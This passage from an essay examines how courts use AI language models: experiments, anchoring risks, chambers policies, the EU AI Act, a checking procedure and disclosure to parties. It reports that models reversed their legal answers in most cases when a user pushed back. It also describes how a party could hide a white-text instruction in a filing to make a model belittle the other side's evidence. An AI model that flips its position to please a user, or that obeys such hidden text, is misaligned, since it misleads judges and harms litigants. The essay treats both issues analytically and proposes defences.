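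If a court relied on such recommendations, the side with the better-written brief, usually the richer side, would gain. Human judges also respond to good advocacy, but Suttle and Lillis didn't test any, so their results can't show whether models make the imbalance worse. Cheap chatbots may even narrow it by giving people without lawyers a decent argument. But a company that knows which model a court uses can try dozens of versions of its brief on that model before filing, which it can't do with a judge.

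Another of their tests matters to judges who argue with a chatbot. Each model first decided a case without seeing any arguments, then read GPT-5.1's argument for the other side. When the argument came in a new conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of cases. When it came as a reply to the model's own answer, Claude did so in 55% to 66% of cases. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its answer in the same conversation. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, also found that counterarguments easily shifted models' answers to constitutional questions.

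If a model changes its recommendation when a judge pushes back, the change may therefore reflect only its tendency to agree with its user. A better test would be to present both sides' arguments in new conversations, once in each order. She would need to run this test on the model she uses, because companies have since replaced all the models in these three studies and the percentages may have changed.

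### What people do with a recommendation

A model's recommendation can influence a judge through automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it, and through anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or opinion to sway later judgment. Anchoring affects judges even without AI. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes an experiment in which anchoring and framing influenced the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges, and a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and automated risk scores, lists several more studies of the effect.

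Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI first draft is an especially strong anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is plausible, but it needs its own evidence because a draft opinion is a different kind of anchor from an arbitrary number.

A careful recent experiment on checking a model's legal recommendations concerns default judgments. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court may rule for the plaintiff after checking the papers. Staff at the main trial court in Los Angeles review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt collection cases, spending about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment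 and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

Researchers working with a court built a tool that runs on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the exact passages it relied on. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without the tool. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster.

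The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some on points that students working alone got right. The gains from good recommendations outweighed these losses. Both groups missed some serious defects. Of 11 reviews in which the student should have rejected the case outright, students working alone did so in 8 and students with the tool in 9. These numbers are small, and the students had ten minutes per case. Court staff know the work better but have less than half that time, so they may be tempted to accept more recommendations unread.

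GPT-4.1, which ignored Wyoming's rule in every run of the accident case, probably did well here because the questions were narrow and the user could open the passage that settled each one. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to accept wrong recommendations when given free-form explanations, and less likely when given evidence they could verify. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman similarly argue that how a program displays an answer affects how critically a judge reads it, using Judge Newsom's queries as an example.

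The largest trial with real judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group got the assistant and training in its use, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

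The training seems to have helped the courts decide more cases. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that by the time 487 judges had completed the program, resolved cases in the median district had risen by 6.3% and appeals had fallen slightly. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of judgments by the same judge from before and after the training, and it picked the later one as better 59% of the time.

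The rise in resolved cases is good evidence of speed. The evidence on quality is weaker, because many losing parties can't afford to appeal and a language model assessing quality may favor the polish that another model adds. A judge who copied an error from JudgeGPT could still improve all three measures. None of these studies ran the most useful experiment, which would give sitting judges a draft opinion with planted mistakes and count how many remained in the signed version.

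Public opinion may not push judges to check a model's recommendations carefully. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. This difference disappeared when a human had the final say over the algorithm's recommendation, even if that person barely reviewed it, though among Black liberals it only shrank.

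### What a judge can check

Finding documents is the easiest of a model's jobs to check. Judicature, a journal for judges, describes how one judge's chambers struggled to locate exhibits and testimony because the court's filing system relies on keyword searches and many of the documents are not searchable. If a model suggests a page, the clerk can open it, so a wrong suggestion wastes a minute. Legal research is similar, since the clerk can read any case the model suggests. A case the model missed is harder to notice, but the briefs help because each party has a reason to cite decisions the other left out.

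Summaries are harder to check. A clerk can use page references to verify what a summary includes, but has to redo the work to find what it omits. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Software that highlighted the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries made them neither faster nor better. If that holds for judges, a model that highlights passages in the transcript is more useful than one that summarizes it.

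A first draft of an opinion has all these problems, and it also reflects choices that can't be checked against a source, such as which issue comes first and which argument gets only a sentence. A clerk could verify every citation in the bakery draft without asking whether the case depends on the meaning of "promptly" or on when the company received notice. Sound reasoning is also poor evidence that the result is right. The models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gave respectable reasons for opposite answers, so a judge who would have signed a draft for the bakery might as readily have signed one for the company.

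How easily a judge can check a model's recommended outcome depends on the question. She can check whether a creditor sued too late by looking at two dates. But whether a Monday visit was prompt depends on how she weighs the contract, the emails and the testimony, so she can check that recommendation only by deciding the question herself.

If she has to do that anyway, the recommendation is more useful afterward. She could write down her tentative decision and reasons, then ask a model for the strongest case against them. A bad answer would then waste some of her reading time. She could also ask for a short draft decision for each outcome and compare them. These studies didn't test either practice, but both avoid giving her a single polished answer before she has formed her own.

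### The comparison with law clerks

Many judges already sign opinions that their clerks drafted, so in some respects a model changes very little. The judge is responsible for the opinion either way. A clerk's draft can also anchor her, and clerks miss arguments and misread cases. Most clerks are recent law graduates, much like the students in the war crimes experiment, so their drafts may be as formalistic as GPT-4o's answers.

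The comparison between a clerk and a model is weakest when it comes to reading the case. A clerk who spends a week drafting the bakery decision has read the transcript and knows what the technician conceded. If a model produces the draft in two minutes, possibly nobody in chambers has read the transcript. The judge, who could once ask the clerk questions, may now be the only person to review the case, and she may spend no more time on it than before.

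A judge can also ask a clerk why the draft leaves out the argument about usable butter. The clerk might remember rejecting it or admit to forgetting it. If she asks a model the same question, it generates a new explanation, which may not describe how it produced the draft, and it may reverse its position just because she asked. A clerk who thinks the judge is wrong can maintain that view for longer, although clerks also have reasons to please the judge, who writes their references.

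A clerk's mistake also tends to stay in one chambers, but GPT-4.1 got Wyoming's rule wrong in the same way in all 100 runs of the Wyoming version. If many courts used one model, they could repeat an error often enough for it to look like settled law, and an appeals court using that model might miss the error.

Judges often tell a clerk how they intend to rule before the clerk starts writing. Doing the same with a model is safer than letting it choose the winner. The judge then has to compare the draft with reasons she already holds, though the draft may still contain better-sounding reasons than the ones that persuaded her.

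The comparison also assumes that the judge knows who wrote the draft. In the CorMedix case, an intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone, so a reviewer would have assumed that a person had read the cases. A judge who doesn't know that a model was involved will probably check the draft as she would a clerk's, by looking for weak reasoning and clumsy writing, which a model's draft may not have.

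## Setting rules for judges and their staff

A judge can check a draft properly only if she knows that a model helped write it. Whether she finds out depends largely on the rules in her chambers, which she usually writes herself in the US federal courts.

### What federal judges reported

The best evidence on these rules is the survey mentioned earlier, which Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 responded. Only 22% of the respondents used AI in their work at least weekly.

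About 33% of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it, and 18% discouraged it without a formal ban. Another 24% had no official policy, although the judiciary had sent interim guidance on AI to every federal judge four months earlier. About 45% said court administrators had not offered them AI training, and 16% weren't sure.

The labels judges give their AI policies are a poor guide to what staff may do. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research. Another, who "permitted and encouraged" AI, forbids staff to generate any part of an order or opinion with it, so the two chambers may have nearly the same rule.

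Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 percentage points, which accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. The 390 judges who didn't answer may also differ from those who did. About 62% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool at work. If 40% of the nonrespondents had, the share for all 502 judges would be 45%, and if 80% had, it would be 76%. Interest in AI could have made judges more likely to answer, and embarrassment could have made them less likely.

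The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the survey listed particular tools, 38% of judges said they had never used any of them at work. When it later asked about tasks, 51% said they didn't use AI in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using a tool. The figures for staff are even less reliable, because judges were answering for other people. One wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI."

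### The main policies

No binding national rule governs AI in federal chambers. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*. The judiciary has not published its interim guidance of July 2025, which offers general suggestions. Outsiders know its contents mainly from a letter the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent to Senator Grassley.

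The judiciary is still preparing successor guidance. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads its 24-member AI task force, said in September 2026 that more guidance could come within a year, according to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). The task force had by then identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations.

American judges have also written guidance for each other. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) offers guidelines from five judges and a computer science professor, who speak only for themselves. It appeared in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. The local D.C. Courts adopted a binding policy in July 2025, which Murph (2026) describes in *Guardrails First*. Judge Howard, who wrote about confidentiality in *Ross*, co-chairs the task force behind the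 policy.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (latest version October 2025) applies to judges, their clerks and other support staff. A year later, the judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* added principles for adopting new tools, under which AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them.

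The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a stricter policy in July 2025 for the judges and staff of the state's district courts, who face disciplinary action for breaking it. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the conduct of federally appointed judges, published guidelines in 2024 that are closer to a set of principles.

| Policy | Tasks | Verification | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
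| US federal interim guidance | No delegation of core judicial functions; extreme caution on novel legal questions | Users independently verify all output | Recommendations on confidentiality and security, unpublished |
| Sedona guidelines | Research, summaries, timelines, routine administrative orders, proofreading of opinions | A human verifies every output | No confidential data unless the user is reasonably confident that the tool protects it |
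| D.C. Courts | Support for decisions, but no delegation of them | The user reviews the output and answers for it | Separate definitions for sequestered (closed) and nonsequestered systems |
| England and Wales | Summaries, presentations, administration; legal analysis and unverifiable research not recommended | Accuracy check before use; judges always read the underlying documents | Nothing in a public chatbot that is not already public |
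| Kerala | Approved tools only; never for findings, relief, orders or judgments | Judges check results; judges or qualified translators check translations | No cloud services except approved tools |
| Canada | No delegation of decision-making authority | Preference for tools with explainable output | Strict information security standards |

### Which tasks the policies allow

All six policies forbid or warn against letting a model decide a case. Few judges report doing so, which limits the practical importance of these rules. Of the 110 judges who answered the survey's question about tasks, two said they used AI to make decisions, and the question didn't cover what kind of decisions. The policies differ more on the work that comes before a decision.

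Dixon and colleagues allow legal research with a language model if the developer trained it on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. This condition is not quite the right one, because a judge should care more about whether the tool retrieves real cases and links to them.

The English guidance does not recommend using language models for legal research, but its concern is new information that the judge can't verify. That concern doesn't apply to a judge who looks up each case in an official database. The government may soon test this distinction. Scottish Legal News' *England* reported in June 2026 that the Ministry of Justice would try out AI assistants for legal research and analysing case material in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases.

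Both documents allow summaries, which seems too permissive given the weak results described in the previous section. The D.C. Courts' guide for support staff goes further. According to Murph, it permits predicting case outcomes and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. A court might predict outcomes only to plan its workload. But if the judge sees a prediction about a particular case, it becomes a recommendation, with all the problems of anchoring.

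Kerala restricts AI at an earlier stage, barring staff from using it to reach findings as well as judgments. This rule can be hard to apply. If a clerk asks an approved tool to find every mention of the Saturday email in the bakery's transcript and the judge then finds that the email arrived on Saturday, the tool has helped the judge reach a finding. A sensible reading would allow this as long as the judge relied on the testimony itself, but a nervous clerk might still avoid using the tool.

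Clough (2025), in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*, reported that California's Judicial Council approved its rules in July 2025 and left courts free to ban generative AI. California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) describes a model policy that covers everything court staff do with AI but covers judges only outside their adjudicative role. A nonbinding standard covers judges when they are deciding cases. Judicial independence is a good reason for caution in regulating how judges decide cases, but as a result, a clerk scheduling hearings has a stricter rule than a judge writing an opinion.

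Some uses of AI have little bearing on the merits of a case and may save the most work. InternetUA reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses AI to transcribe the often handwritten filings of people without lawyers, who brought 49% of its appeals in the previous year. Three federal appeals courts also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings for compliance with technical rules. A misread date or dollar amount could still hurt a litigant, so a judge should keep the original beside the transcription.

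### What someone has to verify

Most of the policies require someone to verify all model output, but none explains how, and the work involved varies widely. Looking up a case takes a minute, while verifying a summary of a three-day trial means reading the transcript. One judge in the survey had carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time and doubted they would notice invented cases in briefs unless the opposing lawyer did.

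The English guidance is the most useful on this point because it requires judges always to read the underlying documents. A judge who has read the company's brief may notice that a draft leaves out the argument about usable butter. But reading the documents takes up much of the time that a summary might save, which probably explains why other policies don't include this requirement.

It also warns about "white text", which a party hides in a document by, for example, typing it in white on a white page. A person can't see it on screen or in print, but a model reading the file can. A dishonest litigant could hide an instruction to describe the other side's evidence as weak, and a clerk who checked every citation in the model's summary would find nothing wrong. Chambers can catch most hidden text by pasting the file's text into a plain text editor, which shows every character in the same color.

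The federal guidance makes people who approve the use of AI accountable along with those who use it. The D.C. policy makes the user responsible for the accuracy of the output. Both rules are sensible ways to assign blame, but a user who has just read a fluent, plausible draft often wants to be finished with it and may miss its errors. If the user is an intern, they are also the person in chambers least likely to know that a description of a securities case is backwards.

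### Which data staff may enter

The English rule on data is the easiest to follow. Judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. The guidance bases this on a claim that chatbots remember every question and can use it to answer other people. That claim is too sweeping, because companies' terms and settings differ, but judges who follow the rule don't need to check them. Dixon and colleagues propose requiring reasonable confidence that a tool will protect the data, which permits more uses but means someone has to check the tool's protections.

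Even a judge who follows the English rule by uploading only public briefs may reveal that she is assigned to the case, a disclosure that worried Judge Howard in *Ross*.

A rule on confidentiality also works better if staff have a safe tool to use. MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes one that New Jersey's state courts built, a commercial language model that runs inside the judiciary's own systems, where only authenticated court users can upload documents and ask questions about them. Federal judges in the survey complained that they had few or no approved tools. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who worked on both the survey and the Sedona guidelines, told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms.

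If a court's computers have no AI tools, an assistant under pressure can use one on a personal phone. New York's policy, adopted in late 2025, applies to judges and employees on both state-owned and personal devices, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *New York Courts Adopt First-Ever Policy on Artificial Intelligence*. It limits them to approved tools and requires training.

### The EU AI Act

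The European Union is the main exception to leaving all this to judges. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those whose providers intend them to help a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The Act treats similar tools for arbitration and mediation the same way.

The high-risk category excludes purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments before publication or handling messages between staff. Another exception covers systems that pose no significant risk and only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improve something a person has already finished. A program that proofreads a judge's completed opinion would probably qualify for this exception, but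 a draft generator that reads the briefs and proposes a winner would not.

Search tools are harder to classify. The Act classifies legal research as high-risk, but its recitals, the explanatory text before its rules, give indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work. A company selling courts a tool that finds relevant passages can argue for the exception for preparatory work, but it would struggle to do so if the tool summarized the law and applied it to the facts.

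Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, and test accuracy and security. The system must record events automatically, and its design must let a person oversee it, understand its limits and override it. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias. Providers of court tools normally assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the product first.

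A court that uses such a system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor how the system performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027.

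The Act's definition of high-risk depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for, so a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because a judge asks it about contract law. A court that officially adopted one for legal research might take on the provider's duties, since the Act imposes them on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. That gives courts a strong reason to buy a product made for them. The rules do much less to control an intern who uses a chatbot without telling anyone, which is how the CorMedix errors started.

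### How the policies would have handled the known failures

The two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025 were docketed before the normal review, which would have violated any policy that requires verification. But none of the American or English policies described above requires the check at a particular step, so a chambers could adopt any of them and still post an unchecked draft. A duty to verify also doesn't help when someone doesn't admit to using a model.

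In the Georgia murder case, the model output came from a prosecutor's proposed order. A policy on how judges and their staff use AI doesn't cover that order, because nobody in chambers used any. Dixon and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they suggest that courts use AI to check whether the parties have misstated the law, and the English guidance reminds judges that lawyers and litigants may have used chatbots. The better solution is a rule covering every text a judge is about to sign, wherever it came from. One judge in the survey had an informal policy along these lines and wrote, "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct."

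*Ross* exposes a different weakness in the English guidance, which suggests using chatbots to get "non-definitive confirmation" of something. That is reasonable for a half-remembered statute, but a judge could also read it as permission to ask whether a dog in a parked car was in danger. Even a correct answer would be a problem, because the fact would come from outside the record. Dixon and colleagues are clearer on this point, warning that a judge who gets information from a model risks relying on material the parties had no opportunity to rebut.

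Few of the policies require courts to record how they use AI. The two federal judges gave Senator Grassley no tool versions or prompts, and may not have kept a record of them. Kerala's policy requires courts to keep a detailed record of each use, including the tool and how people verified its output. The European logs will also help, but an automatic log can't show whether anyone opened the transcript.

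### A procedure for one chambers

The procedure below is designed for a judge with two law clerks and combines the practices that would have stopped the known failures. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **List the approved tools.** The judge keeps a one-page list of tools, with the data that staff may enter into each. A public chatbot might be fine for planning a speech, while only a closed system may receive sealed exhibits or unfinished drafts. Before adding a tool, someone should find out whether the company trains on what users enter, who can read it, how long the company keeps it, and whether chambers can save the full conversation. Anything not on the list is off limits for case work, including on personal phones. Every clerk and intern reads and signs the page on the first day. AI answers at the top of web searches need their own line, because people see them without choosing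 to.

2. **List the tasks.** Staff may use an approved tool to find passages in the transcript, suggest cases to read, build a timeline with page references, and proofread. After the judge has written down her tentative decision and reasons, they may also ask for the best argument against it, or for a draft of routine parts such as the history of the case. They may not ask a model about disputed facts, which witness to believe or who should win. A clerk who wants to do something else asks the judge first.

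3. **Mark the text.** Staff highlight any sentence that came from a model, and the highlighting stays until someone has checked that sentence against its source. A short cover sheet travels with the draft, naming the writer and any tools used. For a proposed order from a party's lawyer, the cover sheet names the lawyer and staff highlight the entire text.

4. **Have someone else check the sources.** The clerk who didn't write the draft checks it, using original documents and not copies that the writer supplies. She applies the four checks described earlier for briefs to every citation, quotation and reference to evidence. She also compares the parties' names with the docket, and any quoted statute with its official text, which would have exposed most of the errors in the Mississippi order.

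To find omissions, she reads both sides' briefs before the draft and lists every argument they make. She then checks the draft for the court's answer to each one. In the bakery's case, her list would include the company's claim that most of the butter was still usable, and she would see that the draft never mentions it. If she read the draft first, its version of the dispute would probably shape her list.

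5. **Keep a log.** For each use on a case, staff record the date, the tool and version, the task, who checked the output and what they found, and they save the prompt and the answer. If the log shows after six months that a tool missed an argument in 9 of 40 lists of the parties' arguments, the judge can stop using it for that task. The log belongs in the chambers files and not on the docket. It is also what the judge would need if somebody later asked how an error got into a ruling.

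6. **Sign off before docketing.** The judge reads the briefs, the final draft and the checker's list, and signs the cover sheet. Only one person in chambers has authority to send rulings for posting, and that person doesn't send anything without the signed sheet. This step turns the review into something that a hurried assistant can't skip by accident.

Checking sources takes the most time. If an opinion has 30 citations and each takes six minutes, the clerk spends three hours on them before she lists any arguments. That may use up most of the time the model saved, in which case the tool isn't worth using for that job. Routine orders with no citations take only a few minutes to check.

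Some judges can't divide the work this way because they have no staff. Five of the 108 judges who answered the survey's question about chambers policy said this was their situation. Such a judge could ask a colleague's clerk to check her longer opinions, under the same duty of confidentiality, or she could do her own drafting and use the tools only to find documents.

Emergency orders are the hardest to set rules for, because a judge may have only a few hours to rule on a request like the one in Mississippi. The safest rule is to bar all model-generated text from these orders. Someone still has to check the parties' names, the wording of the law and the existence of every cited case before the order is issued, which should take well under an hour for a short order.

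## Telling the parties and letting them answer

A chambers that follows those steps will know which tools its staff used on a case, but the parties won't. If a chatbot's answer about the butter helped persuade the judge in the bakery case, the refrigeration company cannot correct any errors in it.

Courts faced a similar problem long before chatbots, when judges relied on confidential reports and later on software whose formula was secret. Those cases show roughly how much a party is entitled to see, though none involved a judge's own use of a language model.

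### A death sentence and a confidential report

In 1973 a Florida man named Gardner killed his wife. The jury advised a life sentence, but the judge sentenced him to death, saying he had relied partly on a background report he had ordered. He gave the lawyers only the portion "to which they are entitled". Gardner's lawyer did not ask for the rest, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the sentence without reading the withheld part.

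In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Gardner's death sentence. Justice Stevens, writing for three justices, concluded that the sentence violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because Gardner had "no opportunity to deny or explain" some of the information against him.

Florida had argued that disclosure would cause delay. Stevens replied that a judge can avoid delay by ignoring the disputed material, and that if it is too important to ignore, the time is well spent. Florida also argued that judges can be trusted with secret information. Stevens thought this wrongly treated lawyers as unnecessary, since debate between opponents is often essential to finding the truth. He did not blame Gardner for his lawyer's failure to ask for the secret information. Stevens wrote that even if a judge had good reason to withhold part of a report from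 a defendant, the whole report would have to go into the record for the appeals court.

*Gardner* is narrower than its language suggests. Two more justices agreed about due process, making five, but all of them were considering a death sentence. A Wisconsin appeals court later saw no reason to treat lesser sentences differently. In a civil case, an American court would probably start from something like *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh what a person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government. Keeping the butter query from the parties would be hard to justify under that test, because the answer could be wrong and sending it to both sides would be almost no burden. But *Gardner* concerned facts about the defendant, so it gives little help to a party who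 wants to see a clerk's research memo or an early draft.

### A risk score with a secret formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with a similar group. The program rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

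The company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not learn how it had weighed his answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence anyway. It distinguished *Gardner* because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and he could correct any wrong answers or argue that the scores were mistaken. The court also held that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, and that reports must warn judges that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned the scores' fairness to minority defendants.

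A judge's private query fails even this lenient standard, because the parties see neither the question nor the answer. A party who received the prompt, the answer and the model's version could usually test the answer by buying a subscription to the same chatbot and rewording the question. Loomis had no comparable test, because he could not run COMPAS again with one answer changed.

The limit on "deciding" factors is much less useful. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and a judge can nearly always say that about a chatbot's answer. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That requirement would expose some bad reasoning, but only where the judge knows what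 influenced her.

### The European right to a fair hearing

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the UK, guarantees a fair hearing in civil and criminal cases. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996) that the parties must in principle be able to know about and comment on all evidence and observations meant to influence the court.

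Withholding material from a party can be unfair even if the material doesn't change the result. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court had sent an appeals court its comments on a case, and nobody showed them to the losing party. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and attached little importance to the comments' effect. It reasoned that litigants need to be confident that they have had a chance to respond to every document in the file.

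*Mantovanelli v. France* (1997) is closer to the butter query. The parents of a young woman who died in a hospital could read and criticize a court-appointed expert's finished report, but they had not taken part in his interviews or seen the documents he used. The court found this unfair because the expert was answering almost the same question as the judges, in a technical field the judges did not know. A chatbot's answer about spoiled butter has both features.

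In cases about French courts, however, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a draft judgment one judge prepares for the others may stay confidential, provided no outsider sees it. So Article 6 probably requires courts to tell the parties about a new fact from a chatbot, but probably not about a draft that only rearranges what the parties said. This is an inference from cases decided long before chatbots.

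### What the policies require

The American interim guidance leaves disclosure to the user, so a judge can consider the question, decide to tell nobody, and still comply. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to Senator Grassley, the guidance recommends considering whether to disclose AI use and to whom, and whether a disclosure practice would be consistent with confidentiality, local rules and professional obligations.

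In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises that judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If a judge suspects that a litigant used a chatbot, the same guidance encourages the judge to ask about it and about what checks the litigant made. It doesn't give litigants a matching right to ask the judge. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, describes how recent English work on disclosure has also concentrated on the parties.

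The Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, at first told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that it had no plans for guidelines on AI and expected to resolve most issues case by case, under the ordinary law of procedural fairness (*Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*). Others who responded to the commission wanted guidelines, partly to maintain public trust. The court issued guidelines in May 2026, according to *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* (Carolino, 2026). The weakness of the case-by-case approach was that a party can complain about an unfair procedure only after finding out about it.

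The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Once its postponed duties take effect, a court that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people will have to tell them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision may also ask for an explanation of the system's role. But the duty to inform covers only human beings, so the refrigeration company would get no notice. The explanation comes after the decision, and neither duty requires the court to reveal a prompt.

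Arbel and Hoffman would give the parties more by having courts treat a model's prediction about a contract as "ordinary, contestable evidence". Their proposal to disclose the model, prompt and settings in advance serves that aim when the judge runs the query herself.

### The arguments on each side

The best argument for disclosure is that the parties find mistakes, as the lawyers for CorMedix and for Mississippi did without knowing that anyone had used a chatbot. With the prompt and the source documents, they could also have checked whether the question steered the model toward an answer and whether any material was missing.

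Disclosure also lets others repeat the work. Arbel published the code and data for his simulations of reasonable people, so a critic can rerun them with different wording. A judge can let others do the same with a single page of disclosure, though the model may change or disappear before anyone tries.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, even a cursory human review reassured most people, so a short note that "the judge made the final decision" may lead people to trust the decision more than the judge's checking justifies. This weakens the argument from public trust.

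The main objection is that judges need privacy to think. A prompt such as "write the strongest case for the worker" suggests that the judge was leaning the other way. If she had to publish every such prompt, she might stop asking for counterarguments, which is one of the more promising uses of a model. Parties also don't receive clerks' memos, many of which probably contain errors that affect rulings.

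These points justify keeping reasoning private, but not new facts. A clerk may not visit the bakery's cold room to measure its temperature, or search the internet for facts about the butter, and then put the result in a memo. The usual secrecy around clerks is fair to the parties partly because clerks are supposed to work from material both sides already have.

Disclosure also carries a stigma. A judge who volunteers that she used AI gives the losing party something to attack on appeal, which she could have avoided by saying nothing. A voluntary system therefore puts candid judges at a disadvantage, and requiring every judge to disclose would remove much of it.

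### A tax judge who volunteered

One British judge disclosed his use anyway. *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), concerned eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted the tribunal to order HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over more documents. Judge Christopher McNall granted part of the request on written submissions, without a hearing, and added eight paragraphs about his use of AI.

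The judge had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's private system, mainly to summarize the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He explained that the application suited this method because both sides' positions were entirely in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He acknowledged that judges generally need not describe such work, but thought it appropriate to do so in the first decision where he had "grasped the nettle" of using AI.

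The parties had written the submissions, so they could check the judge's account of them. For example, the decision lists four grounds on which HMRC opposed the request. If the summary had left out a fifth ground, HMRC's lawyers would have noticed.

McNall's disclosure still leaves gaps. "Principally" implies that he may have used AI for something else, and he published neither his prompts nor the summaries. The parties learned of the AI use only when they received the ruling. These gaps don't matter much in a decision about which documents HMRC must look for, but if the same eight paragraphs came at the end of a ruling on whether a witness lied, the losing party would have very little information with which to challenge how the judge used AI.

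### Why telling them is not enough

In *Gardner*, Florida offered to fix the problem by adding the confidential report to the appeal record. The justices refused, because Gardner's lawyer might have changed the trial judge's mind by explaining or disputing the report before she or he decided. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to ordinary findings of fact. Before the decision, the company has to persuade a judge who is still undecided about the butter, whereas on appeal in a US federal court it has to show that her finding was clearly wrong.

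A party also needs a record of what the judge saw. After *Gardner*, the Florida Supreme Court asked judges who had imposed death sentences whether they had considered information that the defendant did not know about. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alford v. Florida* (1978) describes a case in which the judge answered no, but the defendant still tried to overturn his sentence, citing a confidential part of the report. In the Florida Supreme Court's *Funchess v. State* (1979), the trial judge also answered no at first, but when the court ordered him to clarify, he said that a confidential portion of the report had been in front of him.

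He may have forgotten, or read the first question narrowly. Either way, somebody could find and read the report. If a judge deletes a chatbot conversation, only her memory of it remains, and asking the question again may produce a different answer. Without a log, she could disclose her query in good faith and still describe it wrongly.

Parties won't ask for a log if nobody outside chambers knows it exists, so they need both the record and notice of it. When the model's output could decide an issue, they need that notice while the judge can still change her mind.

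### A graded rule

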